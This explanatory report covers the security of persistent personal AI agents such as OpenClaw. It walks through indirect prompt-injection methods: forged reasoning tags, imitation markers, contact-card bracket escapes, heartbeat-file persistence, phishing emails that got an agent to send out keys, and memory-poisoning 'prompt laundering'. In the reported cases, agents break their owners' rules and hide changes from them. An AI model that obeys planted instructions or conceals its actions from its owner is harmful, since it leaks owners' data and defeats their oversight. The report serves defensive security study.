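# Security of persistent AI agents that run on personal computers and read outside content

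## What is a persistent personal agent, and why is it hard to secure?

A persistent personal agent is a program that connects a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to one person's computer and accounts. It keeps running while its owner is away, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. It can also read the owner's email, edit files, run commands, send messages, and keep notes from one day to the next. The owner usually gives it errands in plain language through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

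OpenClaw is the best-known program of this kind. It is free, open-source software that people install on their own machines or on a rented server and connect to a language model of their choice. The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger launched it in late 2025 as Clawdbot, briefly renamed it Moltbot, and settled on the name OpenClaw in January 2026 (Ying, Yang and colleagues, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, 2026). In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to hand the project to an independent foundation, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026). The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, according to Bangkila's *OpenClaw 2.0*.

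The project grew quickly. The security company Palo Alto Networks, in *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), reported more than 85,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in late January, nearly all of them about a week old. Ying and colleagues give over 200,000 by late February, and Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) give over 330,000 in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, a survey from May. A star is a bookmark that takes one click to add, so these figures measure attention, and far fewer people may run the agent every day. The code has also changed quickly. According to OpenClaw's announcement, 933 people contributed to version 2.0, which contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. A flaw or default setting that a researcher recorded in the spring of 2026 may therefore be gone, so the date of a finding matters more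 here than it does for most software.

Several other agents work in much the same way, though they differ in how much of the machine they can access and how continuously they run. Hermes Agent comes from the AI company Nous Research, NanoClaw is a smaller open-source alternative to OpenClaw, and Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on the desktop.

### An hourly email summary, step by step

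Suppose an owner asks OpenClaw to summarise new email every hour and send the summary by Telegram. The maintainers suggest a similar first use in the 2.0 announcement, where an agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and alerts a parent when homework is due.

The request first becomes a stored job. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the scheduler runs in the gateway, not in the model. The gateway is the long-running process that connects the model to messaging channels, tools and the control interface. It keeps its jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. The model has no clock and does nothing between calls, so the gateway starts it at the scheduled time. A task that starts this way, without a message from the owner, is a background run. In a foreground run, the owner writes a message and waits for the reply.

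For most of its history, OpenClaw had one regular background run, the heartbeat. In the version current in July 2026, OpenClaw's gateway sent the model a standing instruction every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins) to read a checklist file and follow it strictly. The first item on the sample checklist was to scan the inbox for anything urgent. Newer versions convert heartbeats into ordinary scheduled jobs, according to OpenClaw's migration notes. An owner can also use the Gmail trigger in OpenClaw's *Automations* to start a run whenever an email arrives, which lets the sender choose when the agent reads the message.

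Other agents also run recurring or scheduled tasks. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes recurring instructions that Hermes Agent runs inside an existing conversation, with its full history, unlike scheduled jobs, which start afresh each time. Anthropic's desktop app for Claude can run local scheduled tasks with direct access to the owner's files and tools, but it starts them only while the app is open and the computer is awake.

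The gateway next assigns the run to a session, which is a conversation with its own history, as it does with every message that comes in through a channel. OpenClaw supports more than twenty channels, including Slack, Signal, Discord and iMessage. An adapter for each one converts incoming messages into a common format with a sender, a body and attachments, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. Voice notes become text before the model receives them. In the July version, a heartbeat ran by default in the owner's main session and included the whole conversation, which the maintainers estimated at around 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). A fresh, stripped-down session needed 2,000 to 5,000. The maintainers recommend the smaller session to save money, but it also improves security because the model doesn't read a stranger's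 email alongside everything the owner has recently discussed.

The gateway's runtime then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next step. According to freeCodeCamp, the context starts with a base prompt, a short list of available skills, the workspace files, and any settings for this run. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with executable scripts, that gives the agent a new ability. At this stage, the context includes only each skill's name, description, and file location. Most OpenClaw skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

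The workspace files store the agent's character and its past. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, separate files hold the operating rules, the persona and its limits, and a profile of the owner, and all of these are loaded into the context at the start of every session. A daily log records what happened, and the maintainers recommend that the agent read today's and yesterday's logs at the start of a session. Another file holds long-term memory, which only the owner's private main session should load. The default rules file, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, tells the model that it starts fresh each session and that these files are its continuity. The agent retains information between sessions by reading its old notes, not by learning as a model does during training.

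Wang and colleagues describe a more elaborate memory, with an in-memory cache, a relational database and a vector database for retrieval by meaning. The maintainers' documentation mentions a database for transcripts and the memory index, but the memory itself consists of text files in a folder. Any tool that can edit files can therefore edit the agent's memory.

Once the context is complete, the runtime calls the model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool. A tool is a function that the runtime carries out for the model, such as opening a file, running a shell command, loading a web page or sending a message. Here the model returns a request for the new emails. The runtime fetches them, adds their text to the context and calls the model again. The Agent Stack's *OpenClaw Architecture* describes this loop of loading context, calling the model, running tools and saving the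 result. By the second call, the context contains both the owner's rules and a stranger's words. OpenClaw puts markers around the outside text to label it as external and untrusted, but the markers are also text, so they work only to the extent that the model follows them.

The email task needs only two tools, one to read mail and one to send the summary, but the agent normally has many more. On a paired phone or Mac, these can include the camera, screen recording and location. On the main machine, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, an agent with a single owner by default runs shell commands without asking for approval. A sandbox, an enforced boundary around the files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach, would limit the damage the agent could do. The maintainers' documents conflict on whether it is on by default. A diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*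 marks a sandbox as the default, while OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* says sandboxing is opt-in and explains what happens when it is off. *Prompt injection* is more specific, so an owner who has not turned the sandbox on should assume there is none.

At the end, the agent sends its summary by Telegram and may add a line to the daily log, which a later session will read. The owner may see only the Telegram message. In the July version, heartbeat results went to an outside channel only if the owner chose one. The chat history also hid the standing prompt and the routine all-clear replies, although the full transcript could still contain them. In a foreground run, by contrast, someone is waiting for the answer and may notice if it is odd.

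### Where outsiders can write

To influence the agent, an attacker has to get text, code or a network request into one of these parts. Some are open to anyone, but an attacker can reach others only through the agent.

| Part | Intended writers | An outsider's way in |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging channels | The owner and approved contacts | A direct message, if the sender passes the access check, or a post in a group the agent reads |
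| Email, web pages, shared documents | Anyone | Direct: the agent reads what other people wrote |
| Skills | The skill's author | Direct, once the owner installs or updates the package |
| Workspace and memory files | The owner and the agent | Indirect: the agent copies in something it has read |
| Schedule and settings | The owner, and the agent on request | Indirect: the agent obeys a planted instruction to change them |
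| Gateway control interface | The owner | A network connection, if the interface is exposed or has a flaw |

OpenClaw guards the first and the last of these fairly closely. OpenClaw's *Security* explains that, by default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, most channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the model, and groups must be explicitly added to a list. The maintainers document some exceptions, such as container installations, which listen for connections from beyond the local machine. These checks limit who can talk to the agent, but they do nothing about an email or web page that the agent opens while working.

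The rows marked indirect have already mattered in practice. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, investigated OpenClaw incidents in February. It listed changes to the agent's configuration among the common techniques, along with prompt injection and the misuse of tools.

### Orders hidden in text

Most of these attacks use prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker sends the agent a message with instructions that the owner would not approve, such as a request to reveal private files. The attacker needs a channel through which the agent accepts messages.

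In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its owner. The attacker never has to message the agent, so the attack can work even if only the owner has permission to do so.

Older software has a similar problem with a well-understood fix. If a web form passes a visitor's input straight into a database command, the visitor can insert commands of their own. Programmers prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Ying and colleagues point out that a language model has no such separation, because instructions are themselves data and everything arrives as one run of text. The model has to work out from wording and position which sentences it should follow. It often does so correctly, but this is weaker protection than a rule the attacker cannot break,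 because the model has to judge every email correctly, hour after hour.

The owner's instructions can also drop out of the context. Ying and colleagues cite a widely reported case in which OpenClaw deleted a user's entire inbox, with no attacker involved. The mail had filled the context, and when the software compressed older text to make room, the user's order not to delete anything was lost. A safety rule gives little protection when it exists only as a sentence in the context.

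OpenClaw's maintainers write that most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming throughout that someone can manipulate the model.

### The lethal trifecta, and memory

Willison gave the best-known account of when such manipulation becomes dangerous. In 2025 he coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft. As Palo Alto Networks summarises them, the agent has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker can then put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent send the private data out. The theft fails if any one of the three capabilities is missing.

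The hourly email summary has all three capabilities almost by definition. The inbox holds private data, such as bank notices and password resets, and untrusted content, because anyone who knows the address can send mail to it. The agent has the third capability, sending data out, if it can send mail or even just load web pages, since the URL it requests can contain the stolen text. Removing one of the three is sound advice, but it also removes something people installed the assistant to do, whether that is reading mail, using private information or contacting others.

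The trifecta is a test for the risk of data theft, but other kinds of harm don't require all three conditions. An agent that reads a hostile email and can run commands can delete its owner's files even if it has no way to send data out.

Palo Alto Networks proposes persistent memory as a fourth capability. Without memory, a planted instruction can only work during the session in which the agent reads it. An agent with memory may write the instruction, or a paraphrase of it, into its notes, where it can take effect days later, when the original email is no longer in the context. This is called memory poisoning. An attacker could also split an instruction across several harmless-looking messages that make sense only when combined in the agent's notes. The company also faults OpenClaw, as it stood in January 2026, for storing owner commands and scraped web text in the same way, without provenance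 (a record of where each piece of text came from and how far to trust it).

This argument comes from a company that sells security products and is based on the design rather than an experiment, but the reasoning holds up. Memory is not strictly a fourth condition, since theft can succeed without it, but with memory the other three no longer have to be present in the same session. An owner might use one session to read strangers' mail and another for private business, and think the two are well separated. OpenClaw's Gmail trigger does open a separate session for each message, but the maintainers warn that this isolates only the conversation. The session keeps the agent's ordinary permissions over tools and workspace. If it writes to a file that the private session later loads, the two sessions are no longer separate.

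### Who the attackers are

Five kinds of attacker can exploit this arrangement. A message sender writes to the agent or its owner by chat or email, and may be a stranger or another member of a group chat. A web publisher controls a page, search result or document and waits for an agent to read it, perhaps without knowing whose agent it will be. Neither needs access to the owner's machine or has to write code.

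A skill author is in a stronger position, because the owner installs the package on purpose. ClawHub scans published skills, but the maintainers acknowledge in their threat model that no sandbox keeps an installed skill from using the agent's privileges. A network attacker bypasses the model and attacks the gateway like any other server, through an exposed port, a stolen password or a programming error. An attacker who succeeds can give the agent orders as the owner.

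The last attacker is another agent, either hostile from the start or compromised later. Agents take one another's messages and posts as input. Agents on the same OpenClaw gateway can message each other by default, and one that runs without a sandbox can also read the others' sessions. The project allows this because it assumes that each gateway serves one owner or a group whose members trust each other.

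The threat model also ranks the dangers, giving the highest priority to malicious skills, direct prompt injection and the theft of credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open an account). Indirect prompt injection ranks one step below. These ratings reflect the judgement of the project's community, not a count of attacks. The order is hard to defend for an agent that summarises email, because a pairing code stops most strangers who message the agent directly, but only the spam filter keeps their emails out of the inbox.

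## How can a web page or an email give the agent orders?

An email that gets past the spam filter reaches the model in the same run of text as the owner's rules and requests. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies try to separate the parts of this text. They use special control tokens to mark off the system's rules, the user's messages, the model's own replies and tool results, and they train their models not to follow instructions that arrive in a tool result. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy.

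Training of this kind produces a habit, which can fail on text unlike anything in the training data. The companies also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in outside text, because owners want their agents to act on some of it. If a school's email asks parents to sign a form by Friday, the agent should only report the request when the owner wanted a summary, but should act on it when the owner said to deal with whatever the school needs. Whether the request is data or an instruction depends only on the owner's intention. The model has to infer that intention, and an attacker can write text that makes the wrong inference look reasonable.

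Attackers used to forge control tokens. Most providers now filter these out of incoming text, according to McCauley and colleagues, but agent software reintroduces the problem by adding its own markers. OpenClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, defined tags for the list of skills, the model's private reasoning and its final answer. These tags are ordinary text that anyone can find in the open-source code. If an attacker puts the reasoning tag in a web page, the model may treat the attacker's words as a conclusion it has already reached.

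### What the agent can reach

A planted instruction can make a chatbot write a bad answer, but an agent can carry the instruction out. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* that attackers want the same access that makes the agent useful. An agent that installs software must be able to download and run other people's code, and one that manages project files must be able to read and write them.

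Shan and colleagues ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw with six different models. Without added defences, between 17% and 83% of the attacks failed, depending on the model. Indirect prompt injection was only one of six attack categories, which also included disguised commands and requests for administrator rights, so these figures don't measure injection alone. OpenClaw was the same program throughout, so most of the difference must have come from the models. An owner who switches to a cheaper model may therefore be giving up most of the protection.

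Attempts to reach files outside the working folder succeeded most often, with only 17% failing on average. The testers logged commands that reached outside the folder but didn't block them, so only the model's own refusal could count as a defence.

### From a summary request to a standing order

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page to show what a single planted instruction could make an agent do. When the owner asks OpenClaw to summarise the page, the agent ends up contacting the researchers' server every half hour and carrying out whatever tasks it finds there.

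| What happened | The missing check |
|---|---|
| The model read the page, which contained a planted instruction and forged reasoning tags | A filter that removes the agent's own control tags from outside text |
| The model asked for a shell command that would download and run a script | The owner's approval for a command that a summary does not need |
| The script ran with access to the whole machine | A sandbox that is on by default |
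| The script added instructions to the heartbeat file | Write protection for files that the model treats as instructions |
| Every 30 minutes, the model read the file and visited the server for new tasks | A record of who wrote each task, and a limit on the addresses a background run may contact |
| On a later visit, the agent ran a second script that sent out the owner's API keys and tokens | Storage that keeps keys out of plain text files the agent can open |

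McCauley and colleagues name most of these gaps. The check on the background run goes slightly beyond their list, but it follows from how the attack worked. The scheduler started the run, and the model read its tasks with no sign that the newest ones came from a stranger's script.

Once the shell command had run the script, the attackers had the agent's full access to the machine and could have installed conventional malware. They used the heartbeat file instead, to show a way of keeping control that is harder to detect. A virus scanner finds little to recognise in a few sentences of English in a folder of notes, and the attackers can change what the agent does at any time by posting a new task on their server.

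Removing the shell would have blocked this route. But the model also decided for itself which files to read and write, so an attacker could have planted an instruction to edit the heartbeat file directly. McCauley and colleagues therefore borrow a rule from operating-system security that a program's instructions must not be modifiable while it runs. For an agent, this would mean that the model could not edit the text that governs it unless the owner approved the change. OpenClaw breaks this rule by design because its users want an assistant that keeps its own notes and checklists.

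The researchers report no success rate for the attack, so it is unclear how often a model would have followed the page's instructions. OpenClaw's later move from heartbeats to scheduled jobs may have blocked this exact attack, but an agent that can edit its own schedule is still vulnerable to a very similar one.

### Marking outside text

OpenClaw already had a defence meant for this situation, the markers it puts around outside text. Security researchers call this technique spotlighting. The model is instructed to treat the text between the markers as material to work on. The markers add almost no overhead, and without them the model would have to guess where the text came from.

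The February version applied the markers to text from Gmail, the web-fetching tool and webhooks, which are automatic messages from other online services. Other content entered the context unmarked. OpenClaw also removed any copies of the markers it found in the outside text, because an attacker could have used them to end the marked region early and make the rest of the text appear to come from a trusted source.

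McCauley and colleagues got past this filter with markers that differed from the real ones by only a character or a word. The filter checked for an exact string, but the model doesn't need an exact match and treated the imitations as real. In their test, the model dropped the user's request, ran the attackers' Python code and printed nonsense. The filter also let the forged reasoning tags through.

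A marker containing a random code, new for each request, would be harder to copy. But a model that accepts a rough imitation of the marker might also accept one with the wrong code. Even a perfect marker works only if the model follows it, and attackers can keep rewriting their text until an attack succeeds. Stronger defences keep outside text away from the agent's tools entirely or use code to track where the text came from.

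### An order inside a contact card

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, describes a search for content that reached the model without any marking. The researchers connected OpenClaw to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and first tried a familiar trick, writing an instruction into a picture in a colour close to the background. The model did not follow it. They then put a similar instruction into the name field of a shared contact, into a vCard (a standard file for exchanging contact details) and into the label of a shared map location. In all three cases, the model downloaded and ran the researchers' script, which only created an empty file.

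The contact card attack worked because OpenClaw wrote the card's name and phone number between angle brackets and put the result into the owner's message. A contact name can itself contain an angle bracket, so the attacker could close the brackets early, and everything after that looked like part of what the owner had typed. This works much like the attack on database commands described earlier. The messaging app cut the long name short and displayed only the harmless beginning, so the owner had no warning.

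Imperva suggests that the attack using the picture failed because models were trained on many such attacks, while few were trained on instructions in contact cards. That may be right, but the tests also differed in another way. The contact's text appeared to come from the owner, the one person the model should obey, while the words in the picture did not. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

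This attack also works only if the owner passes the contact or location on to the agent. Imperva's hypothetical example, in which the owner asks the agent to look up a new business contact online, is plausible. Imperva warns that widely shared content could reach many agents this way.

The bracket trick exploited a conventional programming error, and OpenClaw fixed it in a conventional way. Version 2026.4.23 moves contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the message and into a separate channel for untrusted details. Imperva saw similar patterns in other, unnamed personal assistants, and notes that no standard governs how software should convert contacts, locations and similar data into text for a model.

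### Requests that hide nothing

Some attacks need no forged tags or invisible text. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), researchers at the security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy a Gmail inbox of invented but realistic business mail, including passwords and customer records. They sent it four kinds of phishing email and tested two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They ran each test twice, once with plain work instructions and once with added rules to be wary of phishing and to verify a sender's identity before acting.

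In the first test, an email from an outside Gmail address, signed by "Dan", the team lead, asked for access to a test system during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent back cloud access keys, database passwords and login details for a server. In the second test, a casual message asked for the week's customer export, supposedly for a presentation. Pinchy sent contact details, contract dates and revenue data for 247 business customers. The added rules made no difference in either test, though in the first Pinchy acknowledged in its reasoning afterwards that it had broken them.

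Pinchy did better against technical tricks. When an email offered a gift card through a fake website, the agent with plain instructions opened the site, entered invented details, and recognised the fraud only when the site rejected them. With the added rules, it refused at once. In the last test, a malicious application requested access to a Google account through Google's real login process. Under both sets of instructions, Pinchy checked where the login would lead, judged the destination suspicious and stopped.

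Varonis calls this agent phishing and distinguishes it from indirect prompt injection. In an injection, the model treats material it should only process as an order from its owner. In agent phishing, the model correctly identifies a request from another person but doesn't verify that person's identity. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the sender is genuine. If a real colleague had asked for the customer export, sending it could have been ordinary office work, but no genuine contact would have a name that makes the agent install software. Varonis concedes that the distinction is not always clear, because any request carries an implicit instruction.

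Spotlighting helps little when the agent's job is to answer outside email, and a filter for hidden instructions would find nothing unusual in a polite question about a spreadsheet. Checking the sender's identity would have helped far more, because Dan's message came from the wrong address, which ordinary code can detect without using the model.

Four scenarios in an artificial inbox are weak evidence for a general rule about what agents can spot. Varonis says its written safety rules measurably lowered the rate of compromise, but does not report the rates. The two serious failures are still hard to dismiss, because they happened with both models and despite an explicit instruction to verify the sender.

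### How often current models give in

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." In March and April of that year, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ran a competition with the UK AI Security Institute in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. According to Towards AI, attacks succeeded against nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

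Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic publishes detailed injection results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The figures in the table come from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Fable 5, and The Decoder for Claude Opus 5.

| Model | What the test measured | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Attacks in a restricted coding environment | 0% over 200 attempts |
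| Opus 4.6 | Attacks on an agent that operates a graphical screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% (2.09% for the older Opus 4.8) |
| Opus 5 | Attacks on an agent that uses a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
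| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark for indirect injection | 2.0% after 15 attempts (5.5% for Opus 4.8) |

In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts each attempt based on earlier ones, which is a harder test than a fixed list of known tricks. The setting matters at least as much. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but when it operated a screen, more than one in six first attempts succeeded. A single "injection score" for a model is therefore a poor guide to the security of an agent that reads mail, browses and runs commands.

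Results kept improving in the autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, ranks it as the company's most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic measures how often an attacker gets the model to follow an injected instruction in coding, tool use, screen control and browsing. Its tests include a safeguard from its own products that lets the older Opus 4.8 answer when a separate classifier blocks a request, so an owner who connects the model to OpenClaw may not get the same protection. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. It also warned that the model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions, so good injection scores don't guarantee that it is safe in general.

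In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 resisted prompt injections well when they came directly through chat, but attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads its owner's email is exposed to attacks through outside content all day. The Decoder reports that OpenAI had already conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

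All of these models have successors. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both date from November. A score for one model does not apply to its successor.

A success rate also doesn't show whether anyone would notice the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, several AI companies and US and UK government institutes, studied indirect injection through another large public competition, which measured concealment as well as success, according to Gray Swan. If a model running in the background obeys a planted instruction and then writes a normal summary, the owner has no reason to look further.

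Owners may not notice a successful defence either. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned nearly identical safety scores in its tests, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 spotted an injected instruction, it described the warning signs and declined. An owner who gets an empty response may assume that the task failed for an ordinary reason and never learn that someone is attacking the agent.

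### What a small failure rate adds up to

A persistent agent may encounter hostile text many times, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more than the chance that any given attempt does. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.998^100), 50% after about 350, and 63% after 500. The assumed rate is in a realistic range, since attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts, which would correspond to roughly 0.13% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

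Only hostile messages count as attempts, so a hundred harmless emails a day add no risk of injection. An owner who receives five attacks a day reaches 500 attempts in a little over three months.

Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 results show. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attacks would have reached a combined success rate of 78.6% after about eight tries, but the attackers needed 200. Attacks probably succeeded almost immediately in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so repeating them in the resistant scenarios added few successes. In an extreme case, one agent in 500 might have a setup that a certain message always defeats, while the other 499 are immune. The average success rate is again 0.2%, but sending the same agent the message 100 times is no riskier than sending it once.

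However, attackers can improve their odds by adapting their messages. OpenClaw is free, so an attacker can install it with a popular model, try thousands of variants in private and send only the one that works. The first message a victim receives may then have much more than a 0.2% chance of working. The risk to a particular owner could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

Failures are also likely to come in clusters, because many owners run the same model behind the same software. In its Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes a single email that goes to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that summarises it. A 0.2% success rate could therefore mean no compromised agents for months and then several hundred in an afternoon, rather than the roughly two per thousand messages expected if failures were independent.

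## How does planted text stay in the agent's memory?

A planted instruction outlasts its session only if it gets into a file that the agent reads later. In HiddenLayer's attack, a script added the instruction to the heartbeat file. Memory poisoning usually needs no script, because the agent already takes notes on what it reads.

### How a stranger's claim becomes the agent's own note

Suppose a stranger sends an email claiming that the owner's accountant has a new email address. The agent reads it during the hourly summary and adds a line to the daily log. Days later, the agent condenses its logs and moves the address into long-term memory. When the owner next asks it to send the tax papers to the accountant, the model finds the address in its own notes, beside the owner's real preferences. The context no longer contains the email or any sign that the address came from a stranger.

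Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which agents come to write to long-term memory:

- The model obeys an explicit request to remember something.
- It follows a standing rule in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant.
- It summarises a conversation that has outgrown the context window, a step called compaction.
- It turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, as Hermes Agent does when it writes its own skills.

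An explicit request has to look like a command, which a filter or a cautious model may detect. For the other routes, the attacker only has to write something that seems worth keeping.

An agent can lose track of where text came from at every step. Dash and colleagues point out that a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from once several sources share the context. Compaction prompts typically don't include an instruction to keep sources separate, and text the model decides to save is usually written to disk without being checked. Repetition also helps the attacker, because a model summarising a long conversation tends to treat a repeated claim as important. In tests on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to exploit.

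The problem is older than OpenClaw. In October 2025, *When AI Remembers Too Much*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, described an attack on a travel assistant that Unit 42 had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and Bedrock added the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. A web page with forged conversation tags got the attacker's instructions into that summary. The planted text targeted only the summariser, so the assistant's visible answer was normal. In later sessions, the assistant quietly sent the user's conversation history to the attacker's server. Amazon replied that its optional filter for prompt attacks, which Unit 42 had left off, provides effective protection.

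A note in memory may be harmless if the model treats it only as information. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would act on such a note, using a harmless habit. The researchers wrote into OpenClaw's memory that documents should include a short review of risks and assumptions, then gave the agent 30 office tasks that didn't ask for one. The agent added the review in 14 of them, compared with none when the memory lacked the note. When the user explicitly told the agent to leave the review out, the number fell to zero. A general rule in memory against unrequested additions reduced it only to four. An owner can therefore overrule a planted habit, but has to know about it or guess at it beforehand.

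### Prompt laundering

In early April 2026, Patrick Walsh of the security company IronCore Labs tested how well this works against a model that resists ordinary injection. He presented the tests at the DEF CON security conference in August and describes them in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*. An OpenClaw agent running GPT-5.4 read a victim's Yahoo inbox every hour and sent summaries by Telegram. Walsh tried to make it forward private mail to an attacker by sending it emails.

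The direct attacks failed. Walsh tried forged roles, false context, encoded text, foreign languages and instructions in verse. The agent told the victim that some messages looked like coordinated injection attempts and left doubtful requests for the victim to decide. Walsh credits both the model and OpenClaw, which by then wrapped emails in markers with a random code and removed fake markers from the text. Walsh cites OpenAI system cards reporting that GPT-5.4 resisted 99.8% of injections in the company's tests, up from 80% for the previous version.

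Even as the attacks failed, the agent saved dozens of lines from the malicious emails in its daily memory files, some copied and some paraphrased. It recorded a fake company policy as a "policy reminder" and a request to send attachments to the attacker as a to-do item. The model had often flagged the original message as suspicious in its summary to the victim, but the notes included neither that warning nor the markers around outside text.

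Walsh calls this prompt laundering. OpenClaw loaded the daily notes in new conversations with the owner but not in scheduled jobs, so the attacker needed to get the planted text into the long-term memory file. Walsh found that file in every context, including those of background runs, although OpenClaw's guidance was to load it only in the owner's private session. An optional background process called dreaming moved recurring facts from the daily notes into the file every few days.

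OpenClaw also told scheduled jobs not to message external recipients themselves, so Walsh tried to change how the agent classified the attacker's address. Over several days, he sent emails saying that the address was another of the victim's accounts and should count as internal. He rarely needed more than four messages to establish a fact. In this case, the job that summarised email recorded the claim after the third message, before dreaming ran. It wrote the claim into the daily notes, the long-term memory and the owner's profile, a file Walsh had never mentioned.

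After that, the attacker could email the agent orders in plain language. In response to one email, the agent changed the script that fetched the mail so that it forwarded all new messages to the attacker. The agent also edited its own instructions to leave the attacker's emails out of the summaries. The victim received no notice of either change.

Walsh compares the effect to the psychological finding that people are somewhat more likely to believe a statement they have heard before. In the agent, the effect can be explained without psychology, because a process that promotes recurring facts will also promote a recurring lie. It is less clear how much repetition contributed to the decisive write, which the summary job made before dreaming had run. The insistent wording of the third email might have been enough.

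Walsh also read the agent's logs to find out why its first attempts to send mail had failed. A real attacker couldn't do this, though someone with a private copy of OpenClaw could have worked out much of the same information. He gives no success rate. The victim also received hourly summaries of the suspicious emails, which could have alarmed them, but Walsh, playing the victim, deleted the emails and thought the matter closed.

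An agent that reads a lot but reports little would give the victim even less warning. Walsh became interested in the subject after hearing an investor describe an agent with access to the email, chats and call transcripts of a 20-person firm. An attacker could send each employee one odd message making the same claim, and the agent would read it 20 times without any employee seeing a pattern.

### One email and no second chance

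Walsh needed several emails and some knowledge of the target. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant text in an agent's memory when the attacker never learns what the agent did with it. They built WhisperBench, a benchmark of 108 cases, and MemGhost, an attack generator.

Each case has a false memory to plant and a question the owner asks later that should reveal its effect. The false memories concern health and safety, money, the reliability of information, cybersecurity and disruption to daily work. The agent collects mail from a real mail server, where one hostile email sits among harmless ones. The owner then asks the question in a new session that does not contain the email. An attack succeeds only if the agent stored the falsehood, its visible reply did not reveal the attack, and its later answer reflected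 the false memory.

MemGhost is a small language model that Zhang and colleagues trained to write such emails. During training, each email went to a simulated agent on the researchers' machine, and another model judged what the agent had stored and what the owner would have seen. An email that left no trace in memory scored zero, no matter how innocent the agent's reply looked. One that reached only the daily notes received a fifth of the credit given for reaching a file that the agent always loads. The researchers used 52 cases for training and kept 56 for the final test, in which MemGhost wrote one email per case.

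| Agent and model | Success in background runs | Success in foreground runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| NanoClaw, GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Hermes Agent, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| Agent built on the Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

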